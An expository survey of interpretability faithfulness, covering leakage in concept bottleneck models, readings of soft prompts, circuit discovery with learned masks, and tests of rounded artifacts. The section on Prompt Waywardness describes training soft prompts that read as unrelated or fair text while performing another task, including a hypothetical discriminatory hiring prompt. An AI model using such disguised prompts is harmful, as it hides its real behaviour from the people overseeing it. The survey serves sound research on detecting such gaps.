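In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues reproduced the effect with four clusters of points in a plane. The last column shows the score each cluster's center would get if the concept network applied a sigmoid to the vertical coordinate.

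| Cluster center | Concept | Label | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | No | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | No | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | Yes | 1 | 0.88 |

Both labels are equally common among the "yes" points and the "no" points, so the hard concept doesn't help predict the label, but the soft score is different for each cluster. In the experiment, accuracy was 85.6% with soft concepts and 49.5% with hard ones. In another dataset, where the correct concept was "no" for every point, accuracy was 98.1% with soft concepts and 47.4% with hard ones.

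Training both networks together encourages the concept network to leak information about the label. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is 1 if at least two are true. They gave the model only two of the concepts. When these two agree, which happens half the time, they determine the label. Otherwise the label depends on the missing concept, so no model that uses only the true values of the two given concepts can exceed 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%, except when training put heavy weight on concept accuracy.

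### Yes-or-no concepts can leak too

Rounding the scores before the second network uses them removes these hidden differences, but it can also remove useful information. In one of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, the concept could not be determined for any point in one class, so uncertainty identified that class. Accuracy was 51.9% with rounded scores and 99.7% with unrounded ones. Lockhart and colleagues also ran the concept network repeatedly with randomly chosen neurons switched off, rounded each result and averaged the answers. This gave 95.2% accuracy on the same dataset and stayed near 50% on the two datasets with useless concepts, but it reached only 59.5% on another dataset where uncertainty should have helped.

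Hard concepts can also carry more information than their names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with random ones, each recording which side of a random plane an image fell on. On the same task of telling odd digits from even ones, one random hard concept gave 55.76% accuracy and 100 gave 78.27%, compared with 92.39% for 100 soft ones. Together, 100 yes-or-no answers locate an image fairly precisely, even though no single plane has a meaning.

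Not everyone would call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) treats hard models as free of leakage by definition, and Ragkousis and Parbhoo's formula also gives zero if the second network receives only hard concepts. The disagreement is mostly about what the word "leakage" covers. With hard concepts, a reader sees every bit that the second network uses but can still misinterpret what those bits mean. If the random planes had plausible names, their accuracy would look like evidence that the named properties determine whether a digit is even.

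Models with meaningful concepts can mislead in a similar way. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) found that image classifiers often achieved high accuracy by relying on concepts that were not present in the image. They consider this functionally equivalent to leakage. Rounding would not fix it, because the yes-or-no answers about which concepts are present are wrong.

### Measuring leakage

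Parisini and colleagues compare how much a predicted concept reveals about the label with how much the true concept does:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

In the eagle and penguin example, the true concept carries no information about the label, while the soft score carries one bit. The label has one bit of uncertainty, so the measure equals 1, its highest possible value. A second measure, ICL, makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

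A model can leak information even when it predicts every concept and label correctly. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on images of simple 3D shapes, giving concept accuracy ten times as much weight in one as in the other. Both models predicted the concepts and labels with 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with their true values, the model with more weight on concepts did as well as a network trained on the true concepts. The other model's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower than that network's because it depended on details of the predicted scores that the true values lack. It was also the leakier model by both leakage measures. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

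These measures are estimates. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested a different measure on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to compute it.

A model can also have a low CTL because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept models, an ordinary concept bottleneck model had a CTL of 0.0523, while a design called ECBM had 0.0017. ECBM predicts the label from the image, so its concepts don't need to carry extra information, but they also don't explain how it chose the label.

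### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary because real lists of concepts are incomplete. If the list for an animal classifier lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognize reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the model remains accurate and its predictions still improve when a person corrects its concepts. Training can encourage this by also minimizing the model's error when every concept is set to its true value.

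That is a good argument for using such models but a weaker one for trusting their explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its list of concepts is incomplete. But anyone can measure the accuracy a hard model loses when its list is incomplete, and the reader sees everything the second network receives. In a leaky model, the missing information affects the label through a value named for some other concept.

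Ragkousis and Parbhoo offer a compromise that makes leakage visible. They first fit a decision tree to the hard concepts, then allow tests on the soft scores where the hard concepts cannot separate the examples any further. In the bird example, the tree would first check whether the bird has wings and then whether the score is above 0.75. A reader can see that the second test uses the network's confidence, and the drop in uncertainty at that test estimates the leakage.

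### Prompts made of numbers

A language model converts text into a sequence of vectors, one for each token. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains a short sequence of vectors to place in front of every input. These trained vectors, called a soft prompt, can work better than a written instruction, but they usually don't match the vectors of any actual tokens exactly. The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to replace each of its vectors with the token whose vector is nearest.

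Rounding each vector in a soft solution to its nearest token can discard information, because infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token. For example, if a vocabulary had only two tokens, at positions 0 and 10 on a line, the values 1 and 4 would both round to the token at 0, even though the model would receive different inputs.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how far this freedom extends. They hypothesized that for any task and any text, some soft prompt reads as that text and performs the task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length. To find such prompts, they added a distance term to the training loss:

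$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - e(t)\rVert^2}{L}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the prompt's loss on the task, $e(t)$ contains the vectors of the target text $t$, and $L$ is the number of tokens. The constant $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets how strongly training pulls the prompt toward the text.

The experiments used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, five classification datasets, and 62 target texts unrelated to the tasks. Of these texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random passages from a large collection. The table compares ordinary soft prompts with those trained to be close to a target text. Word overlap is the F1 score between the prompt's nearest-token reading and the target text.

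| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with target text | Relative loss | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (movie reviews, 2 classes) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 (movie reviews, 5 classes) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC (type of answer) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

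One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy but read, word for word, as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated movie reviews but read as a line of computer code. TREC was the exception, possibly because effective prompts for it are hard to learn. Very short prompts were also harder to disguise, with an overlap below 60% for four tokens. Prompts were easier to disguise with larger models. On SST-2, the relative loss was 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% with the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

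Prompts that read as correct descriptions of their task did no better than prompts that read as irrelevant text. The average relative loss was 1.6% for correct descriptions and 1.4% for irrelevant texts.

Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for these prompts. They started training at the target text's own vectors and used a loss that penalized moving far from them. The experiment therefore shows that misleading readings exist and are easy to produce, but not that ordinary training tends to produce them or that every reading is false. Even in these prompts, words that differed from the target text were sometimes relevant to the real task, such as "terrible" in a prompt for rating reviews.

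Reading a soft prompt by its nearest tokens is unreliable because the text alone doesn't show whether someone chose it to mislead. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could sell a prompt that discriminates against a minority when ranking job applicants, even though its text reads as a fair instruction.

### Reading ordinary soft prompts

Later experiments show that soft prompts can also be unreadable when nobody tries to disguise them. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes four soft prompts of ten vectors each for a small Qwen3-VL model, two for addition and two for multiplication. Their accuracy ranged from 86% to 100%. The nearest token to each of the 40 vectors was the same rare musical symbol, so the addition and multiplication prompts read identically even though they made the model do different things.

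The paper also tests whether the nearest tokens work as prompts, using a larger Qwen3-VL model that finds objects in images. The tokens did better than no prompt on six of eight datasets, where they kept about a third of the soft prompts' improvement, and worse on the other two. These figures don't support the main text's description of the tokens as retaining most of the adaptation. A reader also learns little from the tokens. Training started from the vector for a blank space, and the nearest tokens stayed close to it.

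Restricting a prompt to real tokens removes the hidden information, but the result isn't necessarily readable. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a method that uses the nearest tokens in every forward pass, much like straight-through training. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, a small model reached 38% accuracy with this method, the same as with no prompt, and 62% with soft prompts. Another method, which searches directly over real tokens, found the prompt "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which gave 81% accuracy in classifying movie reviews. When Patel and colleagues also rewarded natural wording, accuracy fell to 71% and the prompt became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely".

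### Asking the model for a description

Newer methods use the language model itself to interpret a soft prompt. In the arithmetic experiment, the model produced nonsense when asked about the vectors alone. When the vectors were placed before numbers, as in training, it could often name the operation. But even with an addition prompt that was 96% accurate, the model often described its task as completing a sequence.

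*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced InSPEcT, a method that copies the activations a soft prompt produces in a model into a second run of the same model. The input to the second run lists descriptions of several other tasks and leaves a gap for the next one, which the model fills in. With two Llama models, the generated descriptions often named the task and all its classes, and they improved as the soft prompts became more accurate. The published results leave out the TREC dataset, where both the soft prompts and the descriptions were poor.

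InSPEcT can also reveal shortcuts. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts to judge how two sentences are logically related, using a dataset in which certain words happen to be common in certain classes. When a description mentioned one of these words, the model tended to predict the associated class too often for examples containing that word. When the description didn't mention the word, the model showed no such bias on average. This is better evidence than a correct task name, because the shortcut is part of the soft prompt's behavior but not part of the task's definition.

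Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a Llama model to translate soft prompts into text. They used the translations as prompts and measured how closely the answers matched the correct ones. The translations scored 0.22 on average and the soft prompts about 0.7, so the translations retained roughly 32% of the total score, compared with 13% for InSPEcT. These percentages don't measure how much of the improvement over having no useful prompt was retained. Correct task descriptions did only somewhat better than the translations, so most of a soft prompt's advantage must come from something a task description doesn't capture.

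The translator learned from task descriptions, and Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that it describes the task but not how the soft prompt solves it. It may therefore give the same text for a prompt that relies on a shortcut and one that doesn't. It also makes plain mistakes, such as describing a prompt for rating movie reviews as one that sorts messages into invitations, retweets and information.

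A translation may also be useful even if the soft prompt contributed little to it. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the object-finding model described images with its soft prompt active, and a summary of these descriptions became a written prompt. That prompt scored 12.5 out of 100 on a detection measure, compared with 10.8 for the class names alone. The same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so on average only 0.3 of the 1.7-point improvement came from the soft prompt.

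## Do circuits found with learned masks explain the model?

A circuit is the set of parts of a network thought to produce some behavior. To find one automatically, researchers give each part a mask, a number that is 1 if the part belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With thousands of parts, there are far too many combinations to try, so several methods relax the masks to values between 0 and 1, train them, and then round them. The network's own weights stay frozen, so relaxation and rounding affect only the description of the network.

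### A mask on every connection

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, mask the connections between a transformer's attention heads and feed-forward layers. One of their tasks for the language model GPT-2 Small uses sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". When a connection is outside the circuit, the component at its end still receives something, namely the signal that the connection carries for an altered sentence with other names. If $y$ is the original signal and $\tilde{y}$ the altered one, a connection with mask $z$ delivers

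$$z\,y + (1-z)\,\tilde{y}$$

At $z = 0.6$, the component receives a blend of signals from two different sentences, which no finished circuit would deliver.

During training, Edge Pruning draws each mask at random from a hard-concrete distribution. It takes a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

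where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\log\alpha$ is the trainable score of the connection. The second formula stretches $s$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off whatever lies outside 0 and 1. The mask can therefore be exactly 0 or exactly 1, which a softmax weight never is. With $\log\alpha = 0$, only about 5% of draws are exactly 0 or 1. With $\log\alpha = 3$, about 71% are exactly 1, and nearly all the others lie in between.

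The first part of the training loss is the KL divergence between the outputs of the masked and the full model, a measure of difference that is zero if the two give the same probabilities. The second part makes the circuit small. If $\rho$ is the current share of removed connections and $t$ is a target, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1(t-\rho) + \lambda_2(t-\rho)^2$$

The target $t$ rises during training, and the method increases $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ while $\rho$ is below it. Because $\rho$ usually ends slightly below the target, Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set $t$ above 1, even though reaching that value would require removing more connections than the model has.

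At the end, the method averages all the masks and keeps that fraction of the connections, choosing those with the largest masks. Suppose ten connections have masks of 1, 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and five zeros. The average is 0.4, so the method keeps four connections and drops the one at 0.6, although an ordinary threshold of 0.5 would have kept it. In practice the threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding removes a signal that the soft circuit was using and strengthens others. As with the weights in DARTS, a larger mask does not guarantee a more important connection.

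### Three ways to a discrete circuit

Other methods use discrete masks throughout training. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiscoGP, which masks individual weights as well as connections. It draws a random soft value for each mask, rounds it to 0 or 1 before computing the output, and uses a straight-through gradient. Its loss has three terms, which favor circuits that give the full model's answer, are small, and leave the rest of the network unable to do the task.

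In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) study small Python-code language models whose weights are nearly all zero. They mask neurons and other single channels. Each mask is a step function of a trainable number, so every forward pass runs a discrete circuit, and the gradient comes from a sigmoid. They also tried the hard-concrete distribution, but it did no better than the step function.

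| | Edge Pruning | DiscoGP | Weight-sparse pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Match the model's output probabilities with few connections | Give the model's answer with few parts, and make the rest fail | Do the task with few neurons and channels |
| Masks during training | Random, from 0 to 1 | Random, 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Signal in place of a removed part | Signal from an altered input | Zero | Average over the training data |
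| Last step | Threshold that preserves the average mask | One fixed choice for each mask | Change the size until the loss is 0.15 |
| Published scores | Discrete circuit | Discrete circuit, and the network without it | Size of the discrete circuit at that loss |

All three papers score discrete circuits, so a discretization gap cannot make the results look better than they are. Bhaskar and colleagues don't report the scores of their soft masks, so the size of the gap is unknown.

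Gao and colleagues apply a step function in every forward pass, which removes the usual rounding problem, but the circuit they analyze can still differ from the one they trained. After training, they search for the number of parts at which the loss is exactly 0.15, and this is sometimes far from the number left by training. They also rescale and shift the circuit's outputs, because the discrete circuits are often badly calibrated. For example, if a circuit scores the right one of two answers 0.5 higher than the wrong one, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.62 and has a loss of 0.47. Multiplying the scores by 4 raises the probability to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13, which meets the target. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this adjustment is principled in general.

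Their training objective also rewards correct answers even where the model makes a mistake, and never compares the circuit with the model. DiscoGP trains on the model's own answers, but Yu and colleagues judge the circuits mainly by their accuracy on the task.

### How well the circuits match

On the sentences with two names, Edge Pruning's circuits matched the full model much more closely than those from two older methods, ACDC and EAP. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that make little difference, while EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. With 200 examples and about 96.6% of the connections removed, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP.

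Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning also recovered two known circuits, finding every connection in both and no others. The circuits are known because a tool called Tracr built each transformer from a short program. One program computes what fraction of the symbols so far are x's, and the other reverses a list.

This is good evidence that learned masks can find the correct circuit, but the cases were very easy. The two transformers have only two and three layers, and removed connections carried zeros, whereas in the GPT-2 experiments they carried signals from altered inputs. The list-reversing model also needed some tuning because it was easy to penalize circuit size too little or too much. Bhaskar and colleagues ended up using 6,000 training steps for it, compared with 720 for the other program. If the correct circuit were unknown, nobody could check the penalty by comparing the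 result with it.

The circuit that Edge Pruning finds in GPT-2 depends partly on chance. Bhaskar and colleagues ran the method with 12 random starts on each of three tasks. The resulting circuits were about equally large and equally faithful, but any two usually shared only 50% to 70% of their combined connections. For two circuits of 100 connections each, that means 67 to 82 in common. One circuit alone therefore doesn't show which connections are necessary and which have substitutes.

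The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a model with almost 3.9 million connections, on expressions such as "(not False) and True". With three worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 connections was 87.25% accurate and the full model 89.25%. Bhaskar and colleagues describe the circuit as matching the model's performance, but the two gave different answers on 8.75% of the expressions. Most of that disagreement doesn't show up in the 2-point difference in accuracy, and the same is true of compressed language models.

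DiscoGP's results are harder to compare with the others. On the task with two names, its circuit was 100% accurate with 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the connections, while the rest of the network was 49.2% accurate, close to chance. On grammatical agreement, such as choosing between "himself" and "herself", the circuit was 98.0% accurate and the rest of the network 26.0%. Yu and colleagues treat low accuracy in the rest of the network as a sign that nothing important was left out of the circuit. But chance is 50% in a choice between two words, so a network that scores 26% must still carry information about the answer, even if it uses that information to favor the wrong word.

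### A discrete circuit with the wrong score

A learned mask can fail in two ways that need different fixes. If the soft circuit scores well but the rounded one scores badly, the rounding is at fault, and annealing or discrete forward passes may help. The other possible failure is that a worse description of the model gets a higher score, which better rounding won't fix.

For example, suppose a model answers "yes" if the signals reaching its last component add up to more than 5.

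- Part P sends 4 if the correct answer is yes, and 0 otherwise.
- Part Q always sends 2.
- Part R sends 6 in 60% of the cases where the correct answer is yes, and 0 otherwise.

The model is always right, with or without R. A single-part circuit keeps one part and replaces the other two with zeros. P alone never exceeds 4, so its circuit always outputs "no" and agrees with the model half the time if both answers are equally common. R alone agrees 80% of the time. If the test also supplies Q's constant signal, P's agreement rises to 100% and R's stays at 80%.

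This example has no soft masks. A search that tried every one-part circuit with zeros would still pick R, and its discrete optimality gap would be zero.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in real circuits. They used four tasks in pretrained language models and ten in semi-synthetic models, whose mechanisms are known. They ran each of four discovery methods 30 times per task, and gave every circuit the same number of parts as a reference circuit for the task, so that no circuit could score better by being larger.

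Geng and colleagues gave each circuit two scores. The first, faithfulness, was the negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. The second, agreement, was the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's or, for a task about years, the share of valid answers. They always used resampling to measure agreement, replacing the signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts. They then compared pairs of circuits from the same method and counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness had lower agreement.

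The table shows the results for the pretrained models. The first two columns of numbers use resampling for both scores, and the last one uses zeros for faithfulness.

| Method | How it chooses connections | Misranked pairs | Average loss of agreement in these pairs | Misranked pairs with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Gradient estimates | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | Gradient estimates averaged along a path | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 37.6% |
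| ACDC | Removal one by one | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | Learned masks | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 42.9% |

Only Edge-SP trains soft masks, so rounding cannot explain the misranked pairs from the other three methods. Geng and colleagues also made circuits without any discovery method, by swapping parts of the reference circuit for parts outside it. With resampling, they found misranked pairs in all fourteen tasks, at rates of 4.4% to 7.8% for the pretrained models. Every circuit in these comparisons was already discrete when it was scored. Perfect rounding would only ensure that a method returned the circuit with the highest faithfulness score, and in these pairs the higher-scoring circuit agrees less with the model.

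### Restoring the model's own signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. The parts of a circuit receive inputs that include replaced signals, and one circuit may perform better on these inputs than another for reasons unrelated to how the full model works.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss of agreement was at least half a point and the faithfulness scores were reversed on both sets of prompts. They kept the circuits unchanged and restored the model's own signals on some connections outside them, trying up to 50 sets of connections for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one set gave the circuit with better agreement the higher faithfulness score on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically the inputs of a single component.

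The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the replaced signals, but it is weaker evidence that the restored signals give the right ranking. If a random restoration had a 30% chance of reversing any given close pair, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 97% of the time. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls and did not test how often the same procedure would spoil a correct ranking. They acknowledge that restored signals can also give a circuit information it would not have computed itself.

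Choosing a better replacement is difficult because each one has a known weakness. Yu and colleagues argue for zeros because signals from altered prompts remain very similar to the originals and may still carry information about the task. Similarity alone doesn't show this, since two prompts that differ in one name should produce similar signals even if that difference decides the answer. Gao and colleagues point to a clearer problem with altered prompts. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name, so the replacement signals still carry the name and a circuit can do well without the parts that copy it. They use averages instead, but concede that these are a weaker test than replacing each removed part with any value it takes in normal use.

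### Is agreement under resampling a good yardstick?

Geng and colleagues' second score also comes from a circuit with replaced signals, so it does not directly measure the model's mechanism. A pair counts as misranked only if we trust this score over the other.

Many of the differences in agreement are tiny. The median loss of agreement among the 959 misranked pairs was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 pairs lost 5 points or more. In three of the four pretrained-model tasks, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300, because each of the 100 test prompts ran with signals from three other prompts. Pairs counted as misranked however small the difference, so some of these reversals may come from the choice of test prompts. A faithfulness score unrelated to agreement would misrank nearly half the pairs, so a score that misranks 13% to 24% is still informative.

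The results with zeros are more dramatic. When Geng and colleagues swapped parts of the reference circuit for the task about years, the share of misranked pairs rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros, and the average loss was over 25 points. These results are also harder to interpret, because faithfulness uses one kind of replacement and agreement uses another, so a reversal may only mean that the two replacements favor different circuits. Someone who shared Yu and colleagues' preference for zeros could say the agreement score is wrong. The choice of replacement makes a great difference even for a single method. On the task with two names, ACDC's circuits for GPT-2 agreed with the model 94.7% of the time in Geng and colleagues' test with resampling, while Yu and colleagues' ACDC circuit was 51.6% accurate with zeros. The circuits came from separate runs and the measures differ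 slightly, but not by enough to explain a gap between near-perfect and random performance.

Geng and colleagues support their measure by noting that the published circuit for that task agrees with the model 99% of the time, and the known mechanisms in the semi-synthetic models 97% to 100%. On a task about completing Python documentation, however, the published circuit agrees with the model only 34% of the time. Either that circuit is a poor description or resampling disrupts it. Either way, a difference of a point or two between such circuits is weak evidence of which one explains the model.

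The semi-synthetic models allow a stricter check because their mechanisms are known. In one of them, the circuit of the known mechanism has an agreement of 97.78%, while all 30 circuits from EAP-IG reach 100%. With zeros, faithfulness was higher for the known mechanism in all 30 comparisons, and Geng and colleagues count all of them as misranked. One of these pairs is among the 96 successful restorations, so restoring signals there moved the ranking away from the known mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, and that they establish a failure only relative to behavior.

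Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that does not depend on replaced signals. One of their circuits predicts whether a Python list should end with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the full model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The test supports the averaging step, but not every connection in the circuit. The work took a researcher about a day, including removing some parts by hand, on a task chosen because its circuit looked simple.

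## How can one check that a rounded artifact is faithful?

A single accuracy figure leaves most ways of being unfaithful undetected. Five steps cover much of the rest:

1. Score the soft model, the hard model and the extracted artifact separately.
2. Compare their answers on each input.
3. Remove or replace parts and measure the effect.
4. Repeat the procedure with different random starts.
5. Report any training that took place after rounding.

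For small artifacts, researchers can also search for counterexamples or check every possible input.

### Separate scores

Scoring the soft model, the hard model and the extracted code separately shows where accuracy is lost. A drop between the soft and hard models comes from rounding, while a drop between the hard model and the code comes from a translation error or a difference in scoring. Lee and colleagues found the large loss between a soft transformer and its program by scoring all three versions.

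The same rule has to score both the soft model and the program. Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a language model's text, and measured accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% for identical text. A gap of that size between a soft model and a program could come entirely from scoring their outputs differently.

### Agreement on each input

Two models with equal scores can still give different answers. Among the compressed language models that Singh surveyed, the typical share of items that only one of the two compared models got right was about five times the typical difference in accuracy. Singh recommends that anyone who calls two models equivalent state in advance how large a difference is acceptable and release the answers to every item. None of the 16 published claims that Singh audited met either recommendation for the tasks in question.

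The number of test items needed to confirm that two accuracies are equivalent is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, d}{m^2}$$

where $d$ is the share of items on which exactly one model is right and $m$ is the largest acceptable difference in accuracy. With $d = 0.12$ and $m = 0.02$, the test needs about 1,855 items, and halving $m$ quadruples that number. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero and gives the test an 80% chance of success. But success shows only that the accuracies are close. In this example, 12% of the answers would still have changed between right and wrong, so a report on a rounded model should give that share as well.

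In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small, ordinary transformers into programs in a simple language, then shorten the programs using trainable gates. They measure agreement directly with "match accuracy", the share of inputs on which the program and the transformer give the same answer at every scored position. Reproducing the transformer's mistakes therefore counts as agreement.

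Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the transformer it came from on at least 90% of inputs. Among transformers trained to recognize patterns such as correctly nested brackets, 14 also worked on longer inputs than they had seen in training, and nine of these yielded an acceptable program. None of the three that failed on longer inputs did. The threshold is lenient, though, because an accepted program may differ from its transformer on up to one input in ten.

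Agreement on a small sample is also weak evidence of faithfulness. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can match the full model on one input while computing a very different function. Adding connections may worsen the match on that input while bringing the circuit closer to the model overall.

### Removing and replacing parts

Comparing outputs doesn't show which parts of an artifact matter. Removing a part and measuring the effect is a better guide to its importance than its weight, as the experiments on removal-based selection in architecture search showed. However, removing parts one at a time can also mislead.

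*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. A small network combines six signals with XOR, and its output always equals $x_2$. Three of the signals are $x_2$, $x_1$ and a second copy of $x_1$. A circuit made of these three also outputs $x_2$, because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. The circuit still works if both copies are removed, but removing any one signal breaks it, so testing one signal at a time makes all three look essential. Testing pairs would reveal the redundancy, but an artifact with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and larger groups can cancel too.

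One can test a description of a network component by replacing the component with it and measuring how well the network still performs. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write short Python programs that imitate attention heads. When they replaced 25% of the heads in three language models with such programs, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. This test is more demanding than comparing attention patterns because the rest of the network has to use the programs' output. However, a head may be easy to replace because it has little effect on the model's predictions, so the 16% would be more informative if compared with the increase from replacing the same heads with something uninformative.

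The result of removing a part also depends on what replaces it. Geng and colleagues found that, with some replacements, the worse of two circuits gets the better score.

### Other runs and later training

One successful run is weak evidence about a method. When Lee and colleagues trained baseline models for addition from five random starts, three of the models never produced a complete correct answer on the test set. On a version of the task with position hints, accuracy ranged from 24.0% to 39.7%.

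In their work on sorting, about 30 retraining runs produced one model that sorted all 19,530 permitted inputs correctly. Because the check covered every input, selecting the best run doesn't weaken the evidence that this model is correct. But its success is little evidence for the training recipe, since five models trained with it made 15 errors on average, compared with 11 for ordinary training.

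Repeated runs also show which features of an artifact are stable. Huang and colleagues report that different random starts can produce different programs, though they are often similar in practice. A rule that appears in only one of five programs probably reflects that run more than the task. But a stable feature isn't necessarily important, because a bias in the training method can recur in every run, as the bias toward skip connections did in DARTS.

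Training after rounding changes what the artifact explains. Suppose a soft model always breaks ties the wrong way, and its rounded version does too. If someone then trains the rounded version on correct answers, it may learn to break ties properly, which would make it a better program but a less faithful description of the soft model. Further training toward the soft model's own outputs is less of a problem. Huang and colleagues refit some components this way, then measure how closely the final program agrees with the original transformer.

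### The program that could not answer seven

Lee and colleagues also looked for errors that ordinary tests miss. One of their tasks, called histogram, is to replace each value in a list with the number of times it occurs there. For 1, 5, 1, 2, the answer is 2, 1, 2, 1. The inputs contain one to seven values drawn from six symbols, and one trained program got every answer in its sampled test set right.

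They then translated the trained model into logical constraints and used Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying such constraints, to look for a permitted input that led to a wrong answer. Z3 found one, seven copies of 4, and they confirmed the error by running the extracted Python code on it. The correct answer is seven at every position, but the program returned six.

A random test set would probably not include this input. If seven values are drawn at random from six symbols, the chance that all seven are equal is 1 in 46,656, so a test set of 2,000 such lists has about a 4% chance of containing a list whose values are all equal.

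Reading the code explained the error. The program correctly counted seven occurrences of 4, but it takes its possible answers from the column names of a weight table, and these ran only from 1 to 6. No training example had seven as its answer, so training never created that label. Rounding did not cause the error, since a soft model trained on the same examples has no label for seven either. The solver found the failure, and the readable code made it easy to identify the cause and see a possible remedy.

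The diagnosis did not cover every error of this kind. Lee and colleagues ran a second model, trained with the same settings from a different random start, on all 335,922 permitted inputs, and it failed on 42. Six of these were the lists with seven equal values. In the other 36, some value occurred six times, and six was an available label. These 36 errors need another explanation, and rounding may have contributed to them. Scoring the soft model on the same inputs would help determine whether it did.

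Lee and colleagues added training examples with counts of six and seven and retrained the whole model from five random starts. All five hard models were correct on all 335,922 inputs.

Even so, a correct program can reach its answers in an unexpected way. Given seven copies of 4, one retrained program scores the answer 7 at 67.80 and the answer 6 at 54.41. The count of seven favors 6 by about 16 points. The answer 7 still scores higher because of the sum of the counts at all seven positions, which is 49 and favors 7 by about 90 points.

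Solvers become slow as inputs get longer. On the related double histogram task, Z3 took about 100 minutes to check all inputs of length seven, counting a start marker, and had not finished checking length eight after eight hours. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of length eight and found no errors, but the longest lists used in training had one more value. Exhaustive testing also becomes impractical for longer inputs, because with six symbols each additional value multiplies the number of inputs by six.

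### Verified against a specification

A proof of correctness shows that a program meets a specification, such as "return the number of occurrences of each value". The proof doesn't involve the soft model, so it doesn't show how closely the program resembles that model.

If each input has one correct answer, a program that is always correct agrees with the soft model exactly where the soft model is right. If the soft model is 95% accurate, the program differs from it on 5% of inputs and reproduces none of its mistakes.

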